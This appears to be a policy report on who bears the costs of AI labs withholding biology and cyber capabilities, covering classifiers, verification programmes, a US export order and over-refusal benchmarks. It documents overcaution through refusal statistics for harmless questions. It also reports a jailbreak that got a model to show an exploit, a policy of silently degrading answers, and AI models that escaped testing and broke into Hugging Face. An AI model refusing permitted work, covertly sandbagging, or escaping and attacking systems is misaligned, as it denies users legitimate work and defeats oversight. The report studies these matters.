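# Who should bear the costs of precautionary limits on dangerous AI capabilities

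## What is being withheld, and what kinds of cost does that create?

Capability withholding means keeping an ability that an AI model has, or could have, from some or all users because somebody could misuse it. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, do this mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A user who asks one of the strongest public models to explain a blood test will usually get an answer from that model, but a user who asks for help designing a viral protein may well get an answer from a weaker model or no answer at all.

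Most people who run into these limits mean no harm. They include students, doctors, drug researchers and staff who defend company networks, and they lose something each time a limit stops them. How much they lose varies with their country, profession and income. Deciding who should bear that loss is partly an engineering problem and partly a problem of fairness. Similar problems arise in climate policy, the control of dangerous biological research and access to medicines.

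### Why a developer would hold an ability back

The main difficulty is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or tool can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they hope to prevent. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make human blood pressure crash. Both examples come from *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which explains why Anthropic, a US AI company, restricted its Claude Fable 5 model. According to the company's own tests, the model can outperform experts on some very complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user abilities unavailable elsewhere. Skilled attackers can also make a dangerous task look like ordinary research, so the wording of a question is often little help in judging whether it is dangerous.

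Outside experts share the worry. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study of 272 international experts, puts AI-enabled cyberweapons and the chemical or biological misuse of AI among the most concerning dangers. It describes dangerous capabilities in general as a low-probability, high-impact risk.

Developers who act on such a risk before harm is proven are taking a precaution. The standard wording comes from Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments agreed in 1992. It holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), applies the same thinking to AI. It accepts what it calls an evidence dilemma, in which a developer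 has to prepare defences against severe enough harms before it has clear evidence of the abilities that would cause them, because waiting for that evidence could mean letting the harm happen.

The best-known critic of this reasoning is the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argues that the strongest version of the principle, which demands regulation even when nobody can show that an activity is likely to do significant harm, "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including inaction, creates some risk. He allows in *The Paralyzing Principle* that precaution can work as a kind of insurance and draw attention to neglected problems.

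The objection also applies to AI. Refusing questions about a toxin makes a poisoning a little less likely, but it may also make an antidote less likely. Sunstein's argument does not defeat the Rio wording, which asks only for cost-effective measures and so already requires governments to count what a measure costs. But it does mean that anyone who defends a limit has a duty to count the people the limit harms.

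### Forms of withholding, from mild to severe

The mildest common form of withholding is a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks or diverts those it judges risky. When a classifier fires on a biology question to Fable 5, the system falls back to Claude Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. The user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger one with text she didn't type.

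Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. It defends the choice by saying the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months until the classifier improved. In August 2026 it narrowed the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing.

Trusted access goes further by giving vetted people or organisations abilities that the developer withholds from the public. OpenAI runs such a programme for people who defend computer systems. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes tiers in which more proof of identity and purpose unlocks more ability. The top tier gets GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant trained to refuse less security work. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, arguing that it is neither practical nor appropriate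 "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves." Those admitted face fewer classifier restrictions, while everyone else remains restricted unless they apply and are approved.

In a staged release, the developer chooses the first users. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations in April 2026 because it thought the model too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for a wider release, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that when Fable 5 went on general sale in June, Anthropic lifted some safeguards on a sister model, Mythos 5, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. In September, OpenAI similarly planned to give the full hacking abilities of its Astra model to only a handful of partners at first, including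 the US government, according to Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (2026).

Geographic and legal bans are harsher because good credentials may not help. The main instrument is export control, a state's legal limit on passing goods, software or knowledge to foreign countries or foreign nationals. The United States used it in October 2022 to keep advanced AI chips from China. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) expected that similar controls might extend to trained models, and the export directive of June 2026 was a step in that direction.

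The strictest limit is for a developer not to train or release a model at all, which leaves everyone without it. A developer can also try to remove one ability and keep the rest, but Shah and colleagues report that this technique, called unlearning, has so far been hard to achieve and may damage too many good uses. The recent examples of holding back a whole model are delays. OpenAI stopped training new models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after a security incident. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei considers a full halt "infeasible and undesirable".

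### Four costs

The most obvious cost is that good work goes undone or goes more slowly. Anthropic advises against using the Fable models for professional biology research and drug development. Under the plan in its *Expanding support for scientists*, even laboratory heads whose credentials the company has checked get only the weaker Opus models for biology and chemistry, though it has begun to enrol people in a separate programme for stronger ones. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) gives the example of virology, where a restriction that slows a would-be bioterrorist may also slow students learning the subject and scientists fighting disease. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) add in *Position Paper* that safety researchers need deep access to models, so tight limits can delay the research that would make later models safer. Several groups have begun to measure how often models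 refuse honest professionals.

Limits can also weaken defence against attackers who face no limits. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Its staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 recorded actions with frontier models from commercial providers. Because the log contained many real attack commands, the providers' safeguards blocked it, unable to distinguish an incident responder from an intruder. The staff then ran the analysis on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, meaning that its parameters are public and anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) notes that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy". It later emerged that the attacking models were OpenAI's and had broken out during testing.

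This is one incident, and it ended well enough. Hugging Face had the skill and the machines to run a substitute, which let it finish in hours what would usually take days and also kept its stolen credentials off other companies' servers. A small firm without such machines would have fared worse. Hugging Face says explicitly that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

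Users may also have to prove who they are. To apply under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, a person needs a verifiable identity, an affiliation, the authority to apply for the organisation and a research purpose that fits its institutional mission. The organisation must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. It must also cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if someone uses its access in breach of the terms, unless it is a government body that the law forbids to do so. These requirements are easier to meet for a large university, which has an office to handle them, than for an independent researcher, who may have no institution. Users may also lose some privacy, since OpenAI warns that its more permissive cyber models may come with limits on arrangements under which it keeps none of the customer's data.

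The last cost is lost ground against competitors. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him putting the usual American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months. After the Hugging Face attack, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models do without trouble, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. His example, which rests on a single developer's account, was a Chinese model that had fixed 15 security bugs after American ones refused. Unlike the other costs, this one falls first on the company that takes the precaution. Whether the public also loses depends on which competitors gain and how careful they are.

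### Errors, and lines in the right place

Some of these losses are false positives, where a safeguard mistakenly blocks or diverts a harmless request, such as a pupil's homework question about cells. Others occur even when the safeguard works as intended, because its designers deliberately restricted a whole class of useful questions.

A classifier's false positives matter so much because malicious questions are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that users ask a model 1,000,000 biology questions, 10 of them malicious, and that the classifier catches 90% of the malicious questions and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It stops 9 malicious questions and about 50,000 honest ones. If engineers cut the false positive rate to 0.5% and the classifier still caught 9 malicious questions, it would stop about 5,000 honest ones.

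| | False positive rate of 5% | False positive rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious questions stopped, of 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Honest questions flagged, of 999,990 | about 50,000 | about 5,000 |
| Honest questions flagged for each malicious one stopped | about 5,600 | about 560 |

More than 99% of the questions that even the better classifier flags are honest. To flag only one honest question for each malicious one, it would need a false positive rate of about nine in a million.

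The classifier may still be worthwhile. Anderljung and Hazell offer a formula for the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, the balance between the misuse a limit prevents and the good use it hinders. It multiplies four ratios: the number of misuses to uses, the harm of an average misuse to the value of an average use, the rate of true positives to false positives, and the limit's effect on the misuses it touches to its effect on the uses it touches. With the numbers above, the first and third ratios multiply to 10/999,990 × 90/5, or about 1/5,600. If a block removes all of a question's harm or value, the fourth ratio is 1, and the limit does more good than harm once the average malicious question does more than 5,600 times as much harm as an honest one does good. At the lower error rate, the threshold is 560 times.

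Falling back to a weaker model lowers the bar again. If the weaker model's answer is worth 80% as much as the stronger one's to an honest user and nothing to an attacker, each false alarm loses the user only a fifth as much, and the bar drops from 5,600 to about 1,100. A question that might help someone start an epidemic easily clears that bar, but a question that any textbook answers wouldn't clear any bar, because an attacker could look up the answer.

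The sum counts the 50,000 flagged questions as if they were spread evenly among everyone who asks, but most come from people who regularly use terms for toxins and pathogens in their work.

Even if the false positive rate fell to zero, a vaccine researcher who asked how to grow a dangerous virus would still get the weaker model, because the rule covers dual-use questions like hers. Most of what Anthropic's August update released was a "safety margin" of very probably harmless questions that the first classifier had caught. The update deliberately kept virology, toxicology and molecular design blocked. A company can therefore have a very low false positive rate while a whole profession is denied the stronger model. Better classifiers will not fix this, because the researcher and an attacker may type the same words. Telling them apart requires knowing who is asking, so researchers could regain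 some of the lost benefit only by proving who they are.

### Who ends up paying

Economists use "incidence" to mean who ultimately bears a cost. A shop may owe a tax, for example, but pass it on to customers through higher prices. AI safeguards can also impose costs on users, sometimes directly. When a biology classifier blocks a request to a Fable model before any answer begins, Anthropic still bills for it. The company explains that free refusals would make it cheap to probe the safeguards in bulk, and says its false positive rates are lowest in the categories where it charges. But an honest biologist whose question triggers the classifier pays for the refusal, then pays separately for the weaker model's answer.

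Other costs extend beyond the people denied access. If a laboratory works more slowly because it cannot use a model, the delay may affect patients who have never used an AI system. If a security team cannot use the best tools, its customers bear part of the risk. Developers lose sales and time, and may recover some of the loss by raising prices.

These limits all address a danger that comes from a few people, and they protect nearly everyone, including those who never use AI. Much of the cost falls on honest people who need the restricted ability or depend on someone who does. They did not create the danger, and they gain no more from the protection than anyone else. The question is whether they should keep bearing this cost, or whether developers, governments or the protected public should cover some or all of it.

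## What do the limits cost scientists, doctors and security workers?

Biologists' losses are the best documented. Anthropic has published figures on how often Claude Fable 5 turned away their questions, and an outside group has tested dozens of models on biology questions that they should answer. The evidence on security workers' losses consists of company figures and a few incidents. There are almost no figures on doctors' losses.

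### Fable 5 and the biologists

Fable 5 went on general sale on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that sent almost every biology question to an older model, first Claude Opus 4.8 and later Opus 5. Anthropic feared that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and cited a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably run offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, which a strong model could speed up.

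Anthropic's other argument, that a broad block got the model to everyone else sooner, is fairly strong for the summer of 2026. If the company had held Fable 5 back until the narrower classifier was ready, about two months later, biologists would have spent June and July with the same older models they used anyway, and everyone else would have had to wait too. The argument is weaker for professional researchers, because the August update left their subjects blocked, with no date for unblocking them.

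Complaints began at launch. Anthropic had promoted the model as a large advance for drug discovery, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash among AI researchers once they learned that the model would reroute questions on biology, chemistry and security. Users also reported that harmless requests set off the classifiers and that sessions stopped partway through a task, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. A stopped session can waste more time than a rerouted question, since someone has to find where the work broke off and start it again.

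AI researchers objected to a different limit. The technical report on Fable 5 disclosed that Anthropic would make the model less useful to people building rival frontier models, without any notice or visible fallback. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, objected to a model that silently makes its own answers worse, and Anthropic dropped the policy after an outcry from researchers. A biologist who sees a fallback notice can take her question to another model, but an engineer who doesn't know that an answer was made deliberately poor might build on it.

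For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules that teach the classifier what to allow, asked inside and outside experts to comment, and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by 85%. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September announcement of the next version, describes that figure more narrowly, as a cut in false alarms on elementary biology and medical questions. Most of the relief therefore went to students, patients and clinicians, and a virologist might see hardly any change. Anthropic has not published the number of fallbacks per user before the cut, so nobody outside the company can say how many remain. If the old classifier diverted 20 of a nurse's questions in a month, the new one would divert about 3.

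### A test of refusals in both directions

A company that wants to look safe can make its model refuse more, and one that wants to look useful can make it refuse less. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, tried to measure both at once. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Massachusetts. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote 542 questions, and each question had to pass three rounds of review. The group then sorted them into three tiers:

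- Catastrophe Avoidance has 249 questions on the narrow set of topics that could help someone cause a mass-casualty event. The group wants models to refuse these to nearly everyone.
- Biomedical DURC has 149. The initials stand for dual-use research of concern, and the group thinks verified scientists should get answers.
- Related Biology has 144 questions that are harmless, or that sit close to a dangerous subject without giving anything dangerous away. Everyone should get answers to these.

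The group asked each of 52 models from ten developers every question ten times. Three smaller models voted on whether each response contained the substance the question asked for, so an answer that came with warnings still counted as an answer. BioTIER-refuse is the share of the 398 questions in the upper two tiers that a model refused, and BioTIER-permit is the share of the 144 harmless questions that it answered. A model that refused everything would score 100% on BioTIER-refuse and 0% on BioTIER-permit.

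The models' refusal scores ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. Most models scored above 98% on the harmless questions. A few from OpenAI, Moonshot and xAI scored between 95% and 98%, and the only models below 90% were Anthropic's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused more hazardous questions than any other model, and also more harmless ones.

| Model and date of test | Hazardous questions refused | Harmless questions answered |
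|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (spring 2026) | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (spring 2026) | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (spring 2026) | 5.6% | about 98–100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (29 October 2026) | about 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (5 November 2026) | about 99% | 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7 (early November 2026) | about 80% | 97–99% |

The last three rows come from SecureBio's later tracking, *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). Opus 5.5 came out with safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1, and in late October it answered harmless questions at about half the rate of the worst model in the original test. A week later it answered about 82 of the 144 harmless questions, up from about 54, a gain of 19 points, while its refusals of hazardous questions barely changed. Anthropic was therefore able to restore about 28 harmless answers with almost no measured loss of safety,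 which suggests that refusing those questions had added very little protection. About 62 harmless questions still went unanswered.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is further evidence that the two scores can move separately. Between May and July, its refusals of hazardous questions rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its score on harmless ones changed by no more than about two points. It was still well short of the Claude models, and no model has yet combined refusals above 90% with a harmless score near 100%.

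These percentages don't give the chance that a model will refuse a practising biologist's next question. Ten of the 24 themes in the harmless tier were deliberately set close to the boundary, including virology, biosafety and the subject of bioweapons, and the Claude models' mistaken refusals clustered there. Someone who works on plant roots would meet far fewer refusals than the average suggests, while someone who works on flu might meet more. Anthropic's models were also more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

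The refusal score hides another burden on scientists. It counts refusing a Biomedical DURC question as correct because the test assumes that the person asking is an unknown member of the public. But Marshall and colleagues think a verified scientist should be able to ask these questions, which make up 37% of the hazardous set. A model with a near-perfect refusal score therefore refuses many questions that virologists have legitimate reasons to ask.

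How much protection the public gets in return depends partly on other developers' models. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 hazardous questions, so an attacker refused by Claude could use another model. But BioTIER doesn't check whether the answers were right or usable, and Anthropic says it fears expert-level help that weaker models can't give. Marshall and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which models from mid-2025, much weaker than today's, gave beginners no statistically significant overall help with laboratory work relevant to virology. However, so many people in both groups failed to finish that the trial could easily have missed an effect.

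### One question, nine attempts

In September 2026 the researcher Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist at the University of Birmingham, ran a much smaller test, described in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026). Quick wrote one question about a laboratory method that uses saponin, a soap-like plant compound, to break open the human cells in a patient's sample so that the genetic material of any microbes is easier to read. They gave the question to Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and four leading open-weight models, some at two effort levels, and Quick graded the models' reports.

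Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 scored 75%, and the open-weight models scored between 60% and 85%, with Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at the top. DeepSeek's better report cost five cents. Opus 5.5's refusal cost two cents, half the price of DeepSeek's cheaper complete report.

One question is weak evidence. A single expert graded the answers, the models got one attempt at each setting, and the two men chose a subject they were already discussing because of a tricky answer from Opus 5. The ranking also depends on the settings. The two models that scored 85% ran at maximum effort, while the Claude models ran one step lower, where Opus 5 tied for first place with Kimi K3. The test does show that Opus 5.5 gave no answer to one respectable question about diagnosing infections, while several free-to-download models answered it well. Measuring how often that happens requires tests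 like BioTIER.

Constantinides also complained that the safeguards were erratic. In one week, he reports, Opus refused to answer test questions about the structure of DNA but freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. A researcher can plan around a fixed rule, but if the rule seems to change from day to day, she needs a second model ready for every long task and has to know it well enough to trust its output.

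### Doctors

When Fable 5 launched, its classifiers treated interpreting a laboratory result or a symptom as biology, so doctors who used it got an older model for much of their work. This lasted until August, when Anthropic promised health professionals more support on clinical tasks. There seems to be no independent count of how often the classifiers have diverted clinicians, before that change or since.

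Their loss was probably modest in most cases, because diverted questions still got answers from a capable model. It may be larger for doctors whose specialities overlap with the subjects that remain blocked. A doctor who treats poisonings routinely asks about toxicology, and Anthropic's description does not make clear when the classifier will treat such a question as clinical and when as research.

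Limits can also hurt patients by delaying research they never hear about. In 2026, Anthropic offered grants for work on rare diseases. One of its examples was a small non-profit institute that studies genetic disorders affecting fewer than 1 in 50,000 births and uses Claude to analyse data and draft regulatory filings. Anthropic told applicants that projects likely to run into its biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions. Such an exemption helps a group that knows to ask and wins a grant. Few other people are likely to be working on such a disease, so delaying one small group can delay the whole field.

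### Why defenders look like attackers

In security work, honest and malicious users often both want to find a system's weaknesses. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) shows how the danger grows gradually. Asking a model to check a program for unused code doesn't help an attacker. Asking it to look for common security flaws helps a little, and asking it to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw, helps much more. If the model then finds targets and runs the exploit against them, it has carried out most of an attack.

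Defenders also routinely look for flaws and write exploits. A security team often has to show that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will agree to take a system offline and repair it. A user's stated purpose does little to distinguish defenders from attackers, since anyone can lie about it. Linder and colleagues gave three frontier models two requests that had different introductions but asked for identical actions, and all three models refused one and carried out the other.

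Linder and colleagues propose that developers ignore how users introduce themselves and judge a request on its technical content. Two of their five measures estimate harm by asking how much of an attack the answer would complete and how bad that attack would be. Two estimate benefit by asking how far the answer would improve somebody's defences and how often legitimate users make such requests. The fifth is the level of skill involved, which affects both harm and benefit because an expert answer gives more to novice attackers and novice defenders alike. An advantage of the scheme is that developers must record the defender's loss as a quantity. It still relies on expert judgement, and Linder and colleagues concede that an attacker can break a job into many small requests that each look innocent.

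This account of how the harm and the benefit are distributed helps explain why companies have been so strict. The benefit of answering is spread over many defenders, each of whom gains a little, while the harm comes mostly from a few skilled attackers. That is a reason to take rare disasters seriously, but it also makes the loss to defenders easy to overlook, because each refusal seems minor.

### What defenders lose

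A defender has to protect every part of a system, while an attacker needs only one way in. The defender's disadvantage grows if the attacker's model answers everything and the defender's refuses every request that resembles an attack, as Hugging Face found when commercial models wouldn't read its own intrusion log. The Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, which advise security professionals, expect attackers with AI to find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them. In a joint report quoted by CyberScoop, they judged organisations "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

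The same CyberScoop article, however, reports that customers of Claude Security, which then used the publicly available Opus 4.8, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. So a great deal of ordinary defence can be done using a model with safeguards, and the losses are concentrated in the tasks that look most like an attack.

Security firms also now compete on access to the strongest models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that advantage in the industry used to come largely from talent, data and infrastructure, and that AI companies now help decide who gets ahead. A firm outside the access programmes may lose clients to one inside, even if its staff are just as good.

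Anthropic relaxed some of these limits in September 2026 with Fable 5.1. The new version may search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 had not been free to do, and users of the company's coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the security classifiers. Part of that reduction came from better detection and part from Anthropic allowing requests it used to block on purpose. Anthropic still diverts requests for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), writing exploits and searching compiled programs for flaws. The rule on compiled programs affects anyone who has to check software bought from a supplier, because suppliers often don't provide the source code.

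### How much the missing ability is worth

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, Fable with strict safeguards and Mythos with looser ones for vetted users. Where both have taken the same test, the difference between their scores roughly measures how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long, general coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, so the safeguards lost Fable about one in twelve of the tasks the model could otherwise have done. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a gap of less than a point between the version 5.2 models on a November test of scientific computing, at 75.3% and 74.6%.

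These tests include few of the subjects that the classifiers screen for, so they are weak evidence of how the limits affect specialists. Protein design is a better guide. Drug makers look for binders, molecules that attach to a chosen target in the body. Anthropic reports that nearly half the binders Mythos 5.1 designed for 12 targets worked when two outside organisations tested them. The usual rate is 10–15%. At those rates, a laboratory would have to make and test about two designs for each success, instead of seven to ten.

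But that comparison overstates what an excluded biologist loses, because she still has the weaker Claude models, not just the usual methods. On Anthropic's own binder-design test, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 82.6%, close to Mythos 5.2's 85.1%. The public version of Opus 5.5 has its safeguards on, though, and in October it refused well over half of BioTIER's harmless questions. For this kind of work, a refusal from the weaker model hinders a biologist far more than being denied the stronger one.

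The gap in ability is wider in security. On CVE Rediscovery, a test based on already catalogued software flaws, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% and Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 81.3%. A defender using the public models therefore has a less capable tool even when no safeguard blocks her. All of these figures come from the developer, and none measures the value, in money or lives, of the work that didn't get done.

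### Who can get the limits lifted

By late 2026, professionals could get past some of these limits by proving who they were. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has the most detailed rules, and it has had three tiers since October.

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it covers | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming that flaws are real | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
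| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised penetration tests and writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

An individual seeking approval needs a paid account, a government photo ID and perhaps a live selfie, and must describe her security work. Approval can be quick in a straightforward case. AppSec Santa (2026) includes an account by a researcher whom Claude blocked one spring morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon.

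Offensive testers have a harder time getting access. A testing firm can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access with a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws or a recognised accreditation in its own name. A smaller firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security and produce evidence of recent work. Freelance testers can't apply for this tier as individuals. Applicants must also attest to background checks, devices under the organisation's control and limits on outgoing network traffic. These requirements are easier for a bank to meet than for a three-person consultancy.

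Approval covers only an organisation's own systems by default. A security firm that wants to use its access for clients has to apply again for each service it offers, and its clients may not prompt the model themselves. Participants must normally let Anthropic retain their data, and the company can narrow or withdraw access at its discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Approved users still run into some blocks on work that their tier allows.

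OpenAI's tiers for defenders similarly offer more capabilities in exchange for proof. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, for biology, is more restrictive. Only select institutions that already have a service agreement can join, and they must request an application through their account representative. OpenAI reviews each institution's biosafety and security controls and its intended use. Those it admits get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, though it still blocks anything associated with weapons. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" doing beneficial work. Scientists who have no institution, or whose institution buys its AI elsewhere, cannot get access through this program.

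Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professional researchers access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. Anthropic built the program with the US government, had enrolled the first participants by September, and had opened applications to life scientists in general by December. Until then, the biologists who most needed the strongest model had mostly been unable to use it for about six months. When Mythos 5.1 launched in September, only a set of US organisations had access to it.

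## What do the limits cost people in other countries?

The safety classifiers treat biologists the same in every country, but exemptions from them have often depended on nationality, as with Mythos 5.1 in September. For 18 days in June 2026, the US government also barred Anthropic from letting any foreign national use its two strongest models without a licence. Nobody seems to have measured how much these restrictions harmed people abroad, so the best evidence is the record of who had access and when.

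### Chip tiers and blocked countries

The US government first sorted countries by their access to hardware. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three tiers for advanced AI chips. Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could buy them almost freely. States under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could buy almost none. Everyone else, including India, Israel and Poland, faced national caps. The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025 because it thought the rule had "stifled American innovation", a phrase quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

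Chip caps work slowly. They limit the data centres a country can build, but a Polish firm could still rent an American model over the internet.

Developers have their own lists of countries where they sell. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sells in China or Russia, and in September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies elsewhere that are mostly Chinese-owned. The United Arab Emirates is on Anthropic's list, so customers there could buy Fable 5.1 at release, according to the technology site tbreak. These blocks also shut out honest people, such as a doctor in Shanghai who can't buy Claude. She can still use Chinese open-weight models, two of which tied for the best score on Joshua Quick's laboratory question.

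### Project Glasswing

Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026 through a programme called Project Glasswing. It named eleven partners, all American: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple, NVIDIA, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026).

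People abroad still benefited, because much of the world runs the same software. Mythos Preview found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and when Microsoft or the Linux developers fix one, a clinic in Lagos can install the fix too. That doesn't help with software that only one country uses, such as a national health records system or a local bank's own code. Its owners would have to search for flaws themselves, with weaker tools.

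On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more members of Project Glasswing, based in more than 15 countries. The Free Press Journal reported that these included India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing members by how many people an attack could affect is sensible for the first few hundred, but it favours global suppliers and large countries. Denmark's entire health system serves about six million people. The programme had about 200 members when Anthropic predicted, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber abilities.

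### The order of 12 June

On 12 June, three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an "is informed" notice from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Such a notice lets the department tell one company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence to export something. This one required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The rules count anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States as foreign, along with any organisation not incorporated there. The order therefore covered a bank in Seoul, a visiting student in Ohio and some of Anthropic's own employees.

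Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a company in a lawsuit over the order. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed on.

Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to a Reuters report carried by iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit the flaw.

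Anthropic objected that other models could do the same. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reports that it ran the exploit test on eight others, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and that all eight produced the same demonstration. If so, the order kept little from China's intelligence services that they couldn't get from a Chinese model. Anthropic was testing its own product and had an obvious interest in the result. But it also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre found Anthropic's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

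The administration was also angry about how Anthropic had handled the flaw. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", which he said had damaged the government's trust. If that was the real grievance, the order was a strange remedy, because it also punished the company's customers.

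### Who went without

At first the order affected Americans and foreigners almost equally, but only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart. If it had been able to check people's nationality, Americans would have lost nothing.

Lutnick's letter named only the two new models, and some early testers kept Mythos Preview. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the American firms Dragos and Cisco were among them, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its access. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, lost the new models while it was still evaluating them. That loss also affects other governments and the public, who depend on outside testers to check a developer's claims.

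Two days after the order, 54 security professionals asked the government to lift it. They argued that taking the best tools from defenders without good reason was dangerous while adversaries were advancing quickly (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*). They also pointed out that other models, including Chinese ones, could find the same kinds of flaws.

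On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. He could change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It included more than 100 companies and institutions, among them many of the largest US firms, according to a Reuters source cited in South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Access now depended on a person's employer rather than their nationality, so an Indian engineer could use the model at a listed American company but not at an Indian company.

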